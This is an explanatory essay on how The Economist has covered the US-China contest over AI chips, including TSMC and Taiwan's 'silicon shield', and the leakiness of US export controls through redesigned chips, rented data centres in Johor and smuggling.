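# The Economist on chips, Taiwan and export controls

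## How The Economist came to treat chips as a strategic resource

The Economist is a London weekly that covers politics, business and technology for international readers and calls itself a newspaper. For years it has followed the contest between America and China over semiconductors, the chips inside computers, phones, cars and weapons. Since the AI boom began, its chip coverage has focused on AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. America limits China's access to these chips through export controls, rules that forbid certain foreign sales or require a government licence for them.

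The Economist's articles carry no bylines, so readers need to know which section an article comes from to tell whether it states the paper's own position. Leaders, the editorials near the front, do state it. Reports, briefings and the columns, which run under pen-names, often contain judgments too, but do not commit the paper to them. Alexander Zevin, whose history of the paper is the subject of Prospect's *What the Economist doesn’t tell you*, made the same distinction, setting aside most of the reportage and working from the editorial pages. The Nightly, an Australian site that reprints the paper's articles, heads both leaders and reports "The Economist", which makes them harder to tell apart.

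James Wilson, a Scottish businessman, founded The Economist in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Gale's *There is no other remedy* (2018) ranks his opening editorial, an argument for international free trade, among the most legendary in the history of the British press. The paper still believes in free trade, and McLellan (2018) illustrated the idea with chips in *The Economist on Silicon Supremacy*, a post on the blog of the chip-software firm Cadence. Apple wants a wafer of chips more than it wants a few thousand dollars, TSMC wants the dollars more than the wafer, and both gain from the deal. Exchange also lets each side specialise, so anything that blocks it destroys value. On this view, a country that can buy chips more cheaply than it can make them should buy them. But the argument doesn't address the worries that a supplier may one day refuse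 to sell, or that an army may not trust the chips it has bought. Much of the paper's writing on chips is about how far those worries should override the gains from trade.

### The supply chain and compute

No country makes an advanced chip alone. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips according to The Economist's *Nvidia is fighting off two threats*, designs its processors in California and owns no chip factories. ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the only extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, the largest foundry (a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs), runs those machines in Taiwan. South Korea makes more than half of the world's DRAM and NAND chips, the two main types of memory, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. ASPI's *The great chips war* noted that America and its closest allies control all the key stages.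 Several of these stages are choke-points, run by so few firms or in so few places that whoever controls one can cut others off.

What AI companies get from the chips is compute, the processing power available for training and running models. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, spend 90 days training a model and that the work uses 40% of their capacity, with the rest lost to faults and to waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

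10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

Export controls limit the first two numbers, how many chips a buyer has and how fast they are. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts Nvidia's H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second, and the H20, a weaker model for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion. On 10,000 H20s the same training run would take about ten months. A Chinese lab could shorten it with more chips, if it could get them, or with software that needs fewer operations, which hardware rules can't prevent.

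### "Chip wars", 2018

The Economist set out its position in the cover leader of December 1st 2018, "Chip wars". Donald Trump was then fighting his first trade war with China, mostly with tariffs. The paper argued that the most important conflict was over technology, chiefly semiconductors. Chips underpin the digital economy and national security, since cars, banks and armies all run on them. Firms from America and allied countries led the most advanced parts of the industry, while China spent more on imported chips than on imported oil. America had recently seen how much power this gave it. When it stopped sales of American components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, the firm nearly collapsed before Mr Trump relented. That gave China's leaders more reason than ever to seek self-reliance, the ability to design and make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

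The Economist accepted that America had good security reasons not to depend on Chinese chips. But it objected to the remedy favoured by protectionists in Washington, which was to split the industry into American and Chinese halves. That would hurt America, because its firms bought from and sold to the whole world. One American chip company had more than 16,000 suppliers, over half of them abroad, and Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones, made about two-thirds of its sales in China.

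Splitting the industry might also be futile. The Economist thought America could slow China but would struggle to stop a country with state money, engineers recruited from Taiwan and firms as capable as Huawei. It cited America's 2015 decision to stop Intel selling its best processors to the builders of Chinese supercomputers, which had spurred China to develop its own. The timing also helped China, because Moore's law, the doubling of a chip's capabilities every two years or so, was nearing its physical limits, and a latecomer would have less ground to make up as the industry moved to new kinds of chip.

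The Economist made three recommendations. America should work with its allies against unfair Chinese practices, such as forced technology transfers, and screen Chinese investments for security risks. It should foster innovation at home by funding research and welcoming foreign talent. And it should prepare for a world in which Chinese chips were "more powerful and pervasive" by testing Chinese products properly and tightening the rules on handling data.

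A companion briefing, "The semiconductor industry and the power of globalisation", gave details to support the claim that the industry would be hard to split. It followed a typical chip from silicon dioxide mined in the Appalachian mountains, through purification in Japan and patterning on Dutch equipment in Taiwan or South Korea, to packaging elsewhere in Asia.

Within weeks, McLellan disputed three passages of the leader. One complaint rests on a slip. He quoted the paper as writing that firms "from outside America and its allies, such as South Korea and Taiwan" led the industry, and wondered why it then contrasted China with them. The word "outside" makes the sentence nonsensical, since South Korea and Taiwan are the allies in question. His second complaint is stronger. The paper said America was ahead of China in making high-end chips as well as designing them, but apart from Intel's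 factories, the most advanced manufacturing was in Taiwan and South Korea. America's hold over the industry therefore depended on allied governments and firms cooperating, which makes the first recommendation more important than the leader allowed.

McLellan's most serious objection was that nobody knew how to prove that a finished chip does nothing malicious, certainly not by examining the chip itself. A buyer can only trust the supplier or find another one. If he is right, the third recommendation fails for sensitive uses, and America would have to keep Chinese chips out of them however good the chips became.

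The futility argument has had a mixed record. The most important new kind of chip turned out to be the AI processor, and the incumbents extended their lead in it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping controls, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's aggregate AI computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. That counts against the idea that a change of technology would favour the latecomer. It does not settle the larger claim that China cannot be stopped, and The Economist has become more bullish about Chinese hardware. Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, quoted The Economist's forecast that in 2026 Chinese firms would push ahead in both designing and making powerful AI chips.

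### Silicon and the Strait of Hormuz

By January 2021 the pandemic had disrupted chip supplies and carmakers were idling factories. In a leader on January 23rd, The Economist compared chip factories with the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. It wrote that oil shipped through the strait had been the great economic choke-point of the 20th century, and that silicon etched in a few technology parks in South Korea and Taiwan would soon take its place. The industry made about a trillion chips a year, or 128 for every person on Earth, and an electric car could contain more than 3,000. The number of manufacturers at the cutting edge had fallen from over 25 in 2000 to three. Matthew Orf, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in a discussion of the article that chips were "becoming the new oil".

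In 2018 The Economist worried mainly that governments would break up an efficient global industry. It later came to see that efficiency as part of the danger, which is awkward for a free-trading paper because free trade is supposed to produce specialisation. McLellan had argued in 2018, borrowing from the management scholar Clayton Christensen, that every American company that bought its chips from a foreign foundry made a sensible choice, but that together those choices took America out of leading-edge manufacturing without anyone having decided on it.

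The Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026 after war broke out with Iran, cutting supplies of oil, gas, fertiliser and industrial chemicals. The IMF warned of a possible global recession. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) contends that the loss of Taiwan would be worse still. The two choke-points are also connected, because chipmaking in South Korea and Taiwan relies on petroleum that comes through Hormuz, as Taipei Times pointed out.

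The comparison with oil still needs care. A country that loses its oil supply can run its lorries only until its reserves are gone, whereas a data centre that can buy no new chips can keep computing for years with the ones it has. A ban on AI chips therefore slows the growth of a country's compute without reducing its existing stock. Stockpiled chips do lose value as better generations arrive, which makes them a poorer reserve than crude oil, but the decline can be slow. Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025) called the two-year-old H200 "still a benchmark to beat" for Chinese designers. Carmakers need new chips for every car, so a chip shortage affects them much as an oil shortage would, and theirs was the kind of shortage *The Economist* was considering in early 2021.

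In another respect, chips are a more dangerous dependency than oil. One cargo of crude can more or less replace another, dozens of countries export it, and governments hold emergency stocks. The Spectator Australia observed that chips have no strategic reserve and no counterpart to the International Energy Agency, which co-ordinates releases of oil. A buyer also cannot easily switch foundries, because a chip is designed around one foundry's process, and a new factory takes years to build.

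A blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan would hurt nearly everyone, as closing the Strait of Hormuz would. Export controls use the same concentration of chip production to deny chips to one chosen buyer while the rest of the world goes on trading. The Hormuz comparison is therefore a fair guide to how bad a disruption in Taiwan would be, but it is of little use for judging whether export controls will work.

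### From trade to race

The Economist continued to report on the cost of lost trade. An April 2024 report on the "tech wars" cited an IMF estimate that ending high-tech trade between rival blocs could cost 1.2% of world GDP a year, or roughly $1.3trn at 2024 prices. That estimate assumes a complete rupture. Controls on a few types of AI chip are far narrower, so the figure suggests what escalation might cost and should not be used as the cost of present policy.

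The Economist's leaders had moved some way from the free-trade position on which the paper was founded in 1843. Miller (2025), in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, linked to one dated July 31st 2025 and titled "America is easing chip-export controls at exactly the wrong time". By December 2025 the paper saw America and China as level in AI software but far apart in hardware, which, if true, makes chips America's main remaining advantage. The hardware judgment has held up better than the software one. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, said that America had roughly seven times China's compute and that its leading labs were six to nine months ahead on models.

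Such leads make sense only if both countries have the same goal. The word "race" also implies a finishing line, and a prize that the winner need not share. American officials talk this way freely. In a clip in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, says America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". People usually take the finishing line to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some expect such systems to improve themselves so quickly that nobody could catch the first country to build one. If they are right, a six-month lead could decide everything, and keeping it would justify almost any harm to trade. If there is no finishing line, a six-month lead brings six months of better products and weapons, and the old arguments about the gains from trade regain much of their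 force.

China may not be racing towards AGI. Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use instead. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, go further and deny that commentators are merely describing an existing race. They compared American and Chinese discussion of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model startled investors in January 2025. American officials took the lab's Nvidia chips as proof that chips were slipping through a choke-point, while Chinese state media took them as proof that a blockade had failed. Talk of a race, they argue, justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of the race. The comparison is good evidence about rhetoric, but it leaves open whether a lead in compute brings real power, since governments can exaggerate a contest that does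 exist.

The paper has examined the assumption more in its reporting than in its leaders. The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* quotes The Economist as finding that China is running a "different kind of strategic race". The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, from the start of July 2026, prescribes policy as a leader would and still measures China's position in time. It says that Chinese labs have fewer chips and that American labs are cracking down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, but that together these delay China by "months, or a year at most". The article treats the delay as too short to matter and does not discuss what America would do with the year. Someone who believed the race had a finishing line would answer that a year might be enough.

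By then the strategic resource at issue was the AI model, and chips were one of its inputs. In June 2026 the American government had put export controls on Fable, a model made by the American lab Anthropic, and lifted them on June 30th. The Economist advised other countries to build their own AI sectors and to make sure their businesses could switch to non-American models running in non-American data centres.

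## Taiwan and TSMC: whether being indispensable protects the island

TSMC makes almost all AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. China claims the island of 24m people as its own, and America arms it but has no treaty duty to defend it. Many Taiwanese believe the chips keep them safe. The Economist has reported arguments for and against this belief.

The Economist's *How TSMC has mastered the geopolitics of chipmaking* (late April 2021) traced the firm's rise to a contract with Apple. TSMC spent its first 25 years making mostly unremarkable chips. In 2012 it won its first order for powerful chips for the iPhone, and Apple paid it handsomely to improve its manufacturing as fast as it could. Some of Apple's competitors then wanted the same. The money started a cycle in which TSMC could charge two or three times as much for a wafer made with its newest process as for one made with the next-best,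 and spent the profits on reaching the following process first as well. The Economist put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced chips at 84% in 2021. The firm had made an operating profit of $20bn on revenue of $48bn the year before, and it planned to invest $100bn over the next three years.

Customers with headquarters in North America supplied 62% of that revenue and customers from China 17%. American and Chinese technology firms both needed TSMC, so neither government much wanted to damage it. TSMC offered to invest more in each country, but its plant in Nanjing made chips two or three generations behind the frontier, and its first American plant, due in 2024, would be behind by the time it opened. The Economist thought such offers looked like "diplomatic theatre". TSMC kept 97% of its long-term assets and all its most advanced fabs, or chip factories, in Taiwan. According to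 industry insiders, Taiwan's government encouraged this as protection against foreign meddling.

America had already upset the balance by making TSMC stop supplying Huawei, which in 2019 was its biggest customer after Apple. *Trade raid* (2025), published in December, reports that North American firms accounted for 77% of TSMC's sales and Chinese firms for 7%. Those shares understate China's dependence, since an Nvidia chip that ends up in Shanghai counts as a sale to an American customer. Even so, TSMC now mattered far less to China than to America, which had forbidden it to make the most advanced chips for Chinese firms.

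### The cover of May 1st 2021

The Economist put Taiwan on its cover the same week it published the TSMC report. The accompanying leader, *The most dangerous place on Earth*, was about strategic ambiguity, the contradictory positions that had kept the peace for decades. China insists that Taiwan belongs to it and reserves the right to invade as a last resort. America recognises the government in Beijing yet protects Taiwan. Taiwanese voters elect governments that stress the island's separateness but stop short of declaring independence.

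The Economist thought this arrangement was breaking down because America had begun to doubt that it could deter an invasion. China's navy had launched 90 major ships and submarines in five years, and America had started to lose war games simulating an attack. Admiral Phil Davidson, America's commander in the region, had told Congress that China might attack as soon as 2027. The paper thought the hawks were too pessimistic. Xi Jinping, China's president, had not begun to prepare his people for mass casualties. An attack would endanger the prosperity on which the Communist Party based its claim to rule, and China's odds of success might improve if he waited. But because nobody could be sure of his intentions, the paper wanted Taiwan to buy fewer big weapons that Chinese missiles could destroy. It wanted America to prepare its allies while assuring China that it would not support a sudden Taiwanese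 move to independence.

Chips take up one paragraph of the leader. If war stopped production at TSMC, the global electronics industry would stop too, "at incalculable cost". The Economist saw a bigger danger in the American navy failing to turn up, because allies everywhere would then know that they could not count on it. The leader treated the chips as making a war more costly, but did not argue that they make one less likely. It also overstated TSMC's lead by putting it at perhaps a decade. According to the TSMC report, Samsung was struggling to keep up but still competing at the top of the market.

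The headline annoyed many Taiwanese. In *Cutting Through the Fog of War in the Taiwan Strait*, Cole (2021) called it alarmist because Yemen and Afghanistan were clearly more dangerous places, but agreed that no other flashpoint was as likely to start a major war. Global Voices (2021) collected sarcastic posts, including one from a Taiwanese user who thanked the paper for leaving the island's future to America and China. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Most dangerous place on Earth* (2021), Chieh-Ting Yeh of the Global Taiwan Institute complained of Western elites who saw Taiwan only as a problem to solve. The complaint has some merit, since in the leader The Economist describes the island as an "arena" for great-power rivalry and advises its government on weapons, but says little about what the Taiwanese want.

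Other critics said the paper had left out Taiwan's friends. A contributor to the Taipei Times argued that China's growing strength could not be judged from cross-strait relations alone, because other countries might come to the island's aid. GZERO Media's *Would China really attack Taiwan* added that Taiwan itself could put up serious resistance. These complaints apply more to the cover than to the leader, which urged America to prepare Japan and South Korea and counted the uncertain outcome among China's reasons to hold back. Some readers welcomed the alarm, and an article in the Taipei Times (2021) treated the cover as a wake-up call. Taiwan's government accepted that the threat was real but said it could manage the risks.

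The paper's doubts about an early attack have held up so far. America's 2026 annual threat assessment said that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027, according to *Taiwan*, The world this wiki's machine-written digest of the paper's articles. The digest gives 2028-32 as the period of greater concern.

### Shield or lever

The idea that Taiwan's chips protect it from attack goes by the name of the silicon shield. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

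1. The world needs advanced chips that Taiwan makes, and nobody could replace them for years.
2. An invasion or a blockade would stop the supply.
3. China would then pay a high price, because it would lose chips itself and because other countries would step in to get theirs back.
4. China's leaders would rather do without the island, at least for now, than pay that price.

Therefore China will not attack.

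In *Trade raid*, The Economist also presented the opposite argument. The article is mostly about a quarantine, short of a full blockade, in which China might claim the right to inspect ships bound for Taiwan or hold up particular goods. Western customers lost an estimated $500bn of sales in the chip shortage of 2021 and would protest at the first hint of disruption. Their governments might accept China's demands to keep the chips coming. China could start small and tighten the restrictions so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war.

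In *Silicon Hegemon*, a study for Rice University's Baker Institute, Collins and Erickson (2023) asked whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading. The Economist reported the institute's suggestion that China might demand the sale of TSMC to Chinese owners in return for lifting a quarantine. The new owners would have trouble running it. TSMC relies on foreign machines, materials and software, and Mark Liu, then its chairman, warned in 2022 that its fabs could not operate without a "real-time connection with the outside world". Liu was talking about an invasion, but a forced sale could also break that connection.

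Both arguments assume that the chips are irreplaceable and that China can cut them off. On the shield view, customers' governments would fight for the chips, while on the opposite view they would make concessions to get them. Which response is more likely depends largely on the kind of attack. An invasion would probably leave no chip supply to recover through concessions, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has suggested destroying the fabs if China invades. A quarantine would leave the fabs standing, and China could let trade resume the next day, so concessions would quickly restore supply. The chips could therefore deter an invasion but encourage a quarantine. Eyck Freymann takes roughly this view in an interview, *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, where he calls the shield real but overrated.

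A quarantine at sea would be less precise than this suggests. Finished chips are small and valuable and mostly leave Taiwan by air, so inspecting ships would not stop them directly. It would instead hurt chipmaking by disrupting its supplies, above all fuel. Taiwan imported about 96% of its energy in 2024, and The world this wiki puts its minimum stock of liquefied natural gas in 2025 at 11 days' consumption. But China could hardly cut off fuel without also cutting power to homes and hospitals, the sort of escalation a quarantine is supposed to avoid.

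Judging which argument is right requires knowing how long customers' stockpiles would last, what America and its allies had agreed in advance to do, and how they behaved in a small disruption. The closest thing to a test came in 2022, when China declared six restricted zones around Taiwan for live-fire exercises. *Trade raid* records that more than 200 ships changed course and only a handful ignored the order. That suggests shipping firms would comply with a quarantine, but it is weak evidence of how governments would respond, since they have navies and more to lose by backing down.

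Shortly before Donald Trump met Mr Xi in Beijing in May 2026, The Economist reported in *Pacific insecurity* (2026) that China was pushing him for concessions on Taiwan. After the visit Mr Trump told Fox News that a $14bn arms package for the island was a "very good negotiating chip", according to Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026). He also questioned America's promise of 1982 not to negotiate with China over such sales, according to The world this wiki's summary of The Economist's coverage after the summit. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that policy had not changed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) called the result "unstrategic ambiguity".

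The package was still waiting for approval in September, when *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reported that China was believed to have threatened to call off the next summit over it. By December, *APEC Trilateral Summit* (Hioe, 2026) explained, some Taiwanese feared that Mr Trump, Mr Xi and Vladimir Putin would decide the island's future without it, as at the Yalta conference of 1945. This counts against a strong version of the shield argument, because America's president was willing to bargain over Taiwan's defence even though America depended on the island as much as ever. It does not prove the argument about concessions, because China was not holding back any chips.

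Taipei Times (2025) carried the blunter view that there is no silicon shield, because America wanted to keep Taiwan out of communist hands long before the island made chips. The writer dates this wish to 1945, which is too early, because Harry Truman ruled out defending the island in January 1950 and sent the Seventh Fleet only when the Korean war began that June. But Taiwan had no chip industry in 1950 either, so the argument still holds. If America would defend Taiwan for its location, the chips add less protection than many Taiwanese think, and Taiwan would lose less by letting some of the factories move abroad.

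### Moving beyond Taiwan

On May 24th 2024, while Chinese forces practised encircling Taiwan, the paper's Schumpeter columnist took a train to Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. In *The soldiers of the silicon supply chain are worried* (2024), a chip executive laughs off the exercise, saying, "Since 1996 China has been throwing missiles." The columnist was more concerned that geopolitics would distort an industry that worked very well. The paper had expressed a similar concern in a 2018 editorial.

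TSMC was already building abroad. *The world's biggest chipmaker needs to move beyond Taiwan* (August 2025) put its overseas expansion at $190bn, including $165bn for six advanced fabs in Arizona. Mr Trump had threatened tariffs, and C.C. Wei, TSMC's boss, said that a smaller pledge "wouldn't even make Trump open his eyes". The firm also had its own reasons to expand abroad. It used 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and could need nearly a quarter by 2030. Land for new fabs is scarce, and with a fertility rate of 0.9 the island will have fewer young engineers to hire.

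TSMC's Arizona project has been expensive. Local permits took longer than the company expected, and Lisa Su, the boss of the chip designer AMD, estimates that chips made there cost up to 20% more than Taiwanese ones. About 1,000 Arizona engineers trained in Tainan for 12 to 18 months, and a similar number of Taiwanese later joined them in America. But the first fab reportedly gets as many usable chips from each wafer as comparable plants in Taiwan, so The Economist's 2021 description of the investment as "diplomatic theatre" no longer fits well. The paper also judged then that the best work would stay in Taiwan, and that still holds. If everything in Arizona goes to plan, Taiwan will make two-thirds of the world's most advanced chips and do nearly all of TSMC's research, and the overseas fabs will lag by at least a generation.

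These shares show roughly how much the move helps everyone else. If Taiwan stopped producing when it made 90% of the most advanced chips, the world would keep 10% of its supply, compared with a third if Taiwan made two-thirds. A third could cover armed forces and some data centres, but the shortage would still be severe, and the American fabs would fall behind once improvements stopped arriving from Taiwan.

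How TSMC's fabs in Arizona affect Taiwan's safety depends on what its customers would do in a crisis. Each fab there gives customers who would fight for the chips slightly less reason to do so, but it also makes a quarantine easier to endure for customers who would otherwise press Taiwan to give in. President Lai Ching-te welcomed TSMC's $165bn plan as the "best model" for a supply chain without China (Bodeen, 2025, *Taiwan's president praises TSMC's $165 billion pledge to build semiconductor foundries*). But when Howard Lutnick, America's commerce secretary, said in September 2025 that Taiwan should move half its chipmaking capacity to America, the vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused, according to Asia Times. One writer in the Taipei Times warned that the idea threatened the silicon shield, while another saw TSMC's growth abroad as a strategic evolution.

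Mr Lai's position is easier to defend than it may look. If two-thirds of advanced production stayed in Taiwan, an invasion would be nearly as ruinous as before, so whatever protection the chip industry gives the island would shrink little. America would also be somewhat better able to hold out against a quarantine. The case weakens as a larger share of production moves abroad, and would weaken further if TSMC's research moved too. In July 2026 the firm pledged another $100bn for America (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, Associated Press).

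### Full factories

New fabs will not create much slack soon. In April 2026 The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that TSMC's most advanced fabs were running at full capacity and that a new one takes two to three years to build. The firm planned to spend about $55bn in 2026, up 34% on the year before. But its sales had grown faster than its investment, so this was a third of sales, compared with around half in 2022. Customers who could not get the latest AI chips were turning to older ones. Renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost about 30% more than in November.

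The paper blamed the shortage on a mismatch in spending. Since 2024 five big cloud-computing companies had raised their planned annual investment by 190%, to $677bn, while about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only 45%, to $223bn. A later version of the article, *Silicon ceiling* (2026), put the cloud companies' figure at more than $750bn. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* puts more of the blame on TSMC for not investing enough after ChatGPT appeared. But a leading fab costs about $20bn, and if demand collapsed TSMC would be left with an idle factory. In June Mr Wei told shareholders that the firm would not be able to meet demand for a long time (Cabili, 2026, *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*).

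The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use American AI's reliance on Taiwan to make a business case for the island's stability, both at home and in Beijing. But AI companies might not be the first to demand concessions in a crisis, because data centres can keep running on the chips they already have, while carmakers need new ones. The rise in H100 rents suggests that companies with computing capacity to rent out could even charge more for it. Fabs in Arizona could not make up the shortfall for everyone else, because when every advanced fab is full, an extra chip for one customer means one fewer for another.

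## Why the paper thinks controls on AI chips leak

TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, but America claims the right to decide who may buy them. The Economist's *The history and limits of America’s favourite new economic weapon*, which ran in print in February 2023 as "Chains of control", explains that this claim rests on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. The rule reaches almost every chip factory because almost all of them contain American tools that are hard to replace.

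The idea dates from 1959, but officials made little use of it until the 2010s. In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of companies that nobody may supply with American technology without permission. Suppliers found that the rules still let them ship to Huawei from outside America. Many did, which infuriated the administration and annoyed chipmakers with factories in America, who lobbied for a rule that would bind everyone. They got it in August 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the next year. America then used the same kind of rule against Russia's arms industry in February 2022 and against advanced computing in China as a whole on October 7th that year.

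The October 2022 rules covered AI chips, the software for designing advanced chips and the machines for making them. Within a week, The Economist warned in *America curbs Chinese access to advanced computing* (2022) that "Even legal export controls are leaky" and that the enforcers' workload had grown much faster than their budget. "Chains of control", however, reported that the rules were hurting Chinese AI companies and chipmakers, and that strong Japanese and Dutch controls would leave China "firmly barred" from advanced semiconductors.

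The campaign against Huawei was an easy case because it involved one famous buyer and a few big suppliers. TSMC knows whose designs it is making, and it stopped selling advanced chips to Chinese customers immediately. Nobody can see as clearly what happens after Nvidia sells a chip to a server-maker, which sells the server to a data-centre company, which rents it to someone else.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

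The first leaks were legal. The 2022 rules barred chips that exceeded two thresholds at once, one for computing power and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The Economist later misidentified the second as memory bandwidth. Nvidia responded to the rules with the H800, which stayed just under the limits. In October 2023 America barred any chip with too much computing power, however slow its connections, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit that rule.

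Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get round the rules, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In January 2024 The Economist's *Why America's controls on sales of AI tech to China are so leaky* called this bombastic, since her department had taken a year to deal with the previous redesign. The article also said that chip companies do most of the enforcing, because they have to check that a customer is not a front for someone else. Nvidia's quarterly sales to Singapore, which had not joined the American controls, had grown fivefold in a year.

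In the article, The Economist concluded that America's campaign might be "both ineffective and counterproductive", because China was good at finding loopholes and the campaign drove Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and invest in their own technology. These two complaints are in tension, because if banned chips were easy to get, Chinese companies would have little reason to settle for Huawei's.

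The Economist thought the Chinese army was the customer best placed to use the workarounds. An army can do a good deal with a few hundred chips, while an AI lab needs tens of thousands, so the controls could fail to keep chips from the army and still limit the labs' supply. Whether that counts as failure depends on what America wants. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that it should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, and leaky controls can still serve that aim.

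### The back door in Johor

In May 2025 The Economist published an investigation, *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. It described how Chinese companies rented computing power in data centres abroad and how smugglers moved chips into China through third countries.

The rented computers were often in Johor, a Malaysian state just across the border from Singapore. Knight Frank, a property consultancy, put Johor's data-centre capacity at 10 megawatts in early 2021 and more than 1,500 by 2024. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was one of the Chinese firms renting there. In the first quarter of 2025 Taiwan shipped $3.6bn of graphics processors, the kind used for AI, to Malaysia, nearly as much as in all of 2024.

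These figures need careful reading. The megawatts include data centres that were still being built or only planned. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had also set up in Johor. The trade figures show that a lot of processors went to Malaysia, but not who used them. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because new American restrictions were due on May 15th.

The evidence on smuggling was more direct. An industry executive told The Economist that intermediaries sold banned Nvidia chips at a mark-up of 30-50%. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think-tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024. BIS had one export-control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, and faced a 12% budget cut. The paper concluded that innovating faster would serve America better than trying to "clamp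 down harder".

### The leader on the diffusion rule

The restrictions due on May 15th were the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had announced in its last days. It put 18 close allies in a top tier with no restrictions and about 120 countries, including India and Singapore, in a middle tier with quotas. China and Russia were in the bottom tier and could buy nothing. Donald Trump's administration said on May 7th that it would drop the rule, and according to Reason, the order to scrap it came on May 13th. The Economist backed the decision in a leader, *Donald Trump is right to ditch Joe Biden’s chip-export rules* (2025).

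The leader accepted that narrow controls can work, since the ban on selling EUV lithography machines to China had delayed its efforts to make the most advanced chips. ASML sells only about 50 of the machines a year, and each weighs more than 100 tonnes. Nvidia alone expected to sell over 6m AI chips in 2025, or 120,000 for every EUV machine. The Economist thought tracking the chips around the world would be impossible, especially for an agency as short-staffed as BIS.

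The contrast is sound as far as it goes, but the machines' size is not enough to enforce a ban. *Tech war or phony war*, an academic study of the controls on chipmaking equipment, found American licensing "surprisingly loose". It said this was why SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, could make the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. ASML's older lithography machines are hard to hide too, yet The Economist had reported in January 2024 that legal sales to China accounted for almost half of the company's latest quarterly revenue. The EUV ban worked because the machines were easy to track and governments refused to let any through.

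The Economist argued that a global licensing system would do little to stop China but would push the middle countries towards Chinese suppliers, whose chips would be easier to obtain. If Mr Trump used chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks, many countries might also come to see American suppliers as unreliable.

In 2025 this was more a warning than a description of the market, because Huawei's output was still tiny next to Nvidia's. The rule was also less strict for small buyers than the leader's "labyrinthine licensing regime" suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company in a middle country could import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each such country could have up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with America.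 Most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000.

The leader's last premise was that controls on China have a "half-life", because they give Chinese firms a reason to develop alternatives. If so, even a control with no leaks would become less effective over time, though it would still matter how much China had to do without in the meantime.

### A leaky control can still bite

The leader said that chip controls "at best" gain some time and "at worst" do not work at all. The paper's own figures are evidence against the worst case. If Chinese buyers pay a mark-up of 30-50%, a company with a fixed budget gets roughly a quarter to a third fewer chips. Some buyers could not get enough at any price. City Journal quotes Liang Wenfeng, the boss of DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

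Controls can still limit China's supply of chips even if a large share of those chips are smuggled. Suppose China would have bought 100 chips in a free market, but under controls it buys or makes 30 legally and smuggles 15. A third of its chips are then smuggled, but it has fewer than half as many as it wanted.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6m. The middle figure was about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, so China had around 9% of the world's compute, including the smuggled chips. Before the controls, China had provided about 22% of Nvidia's revenue.

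That comparison is rough, because one figure covers every maker's chips and the other covers one company's sales. In *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think-tank, writes that America's share of AI computing power has risen from 51% to 74% since October 2022, while China's has fallen from 33% to 14%. He takes this as proof that the controls work, but American cloud companies have spent so heavily on data centres that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. The controls must have contributed to the fall, or nobody would pay extra for smuggled chips, but these figures don't measure how much.

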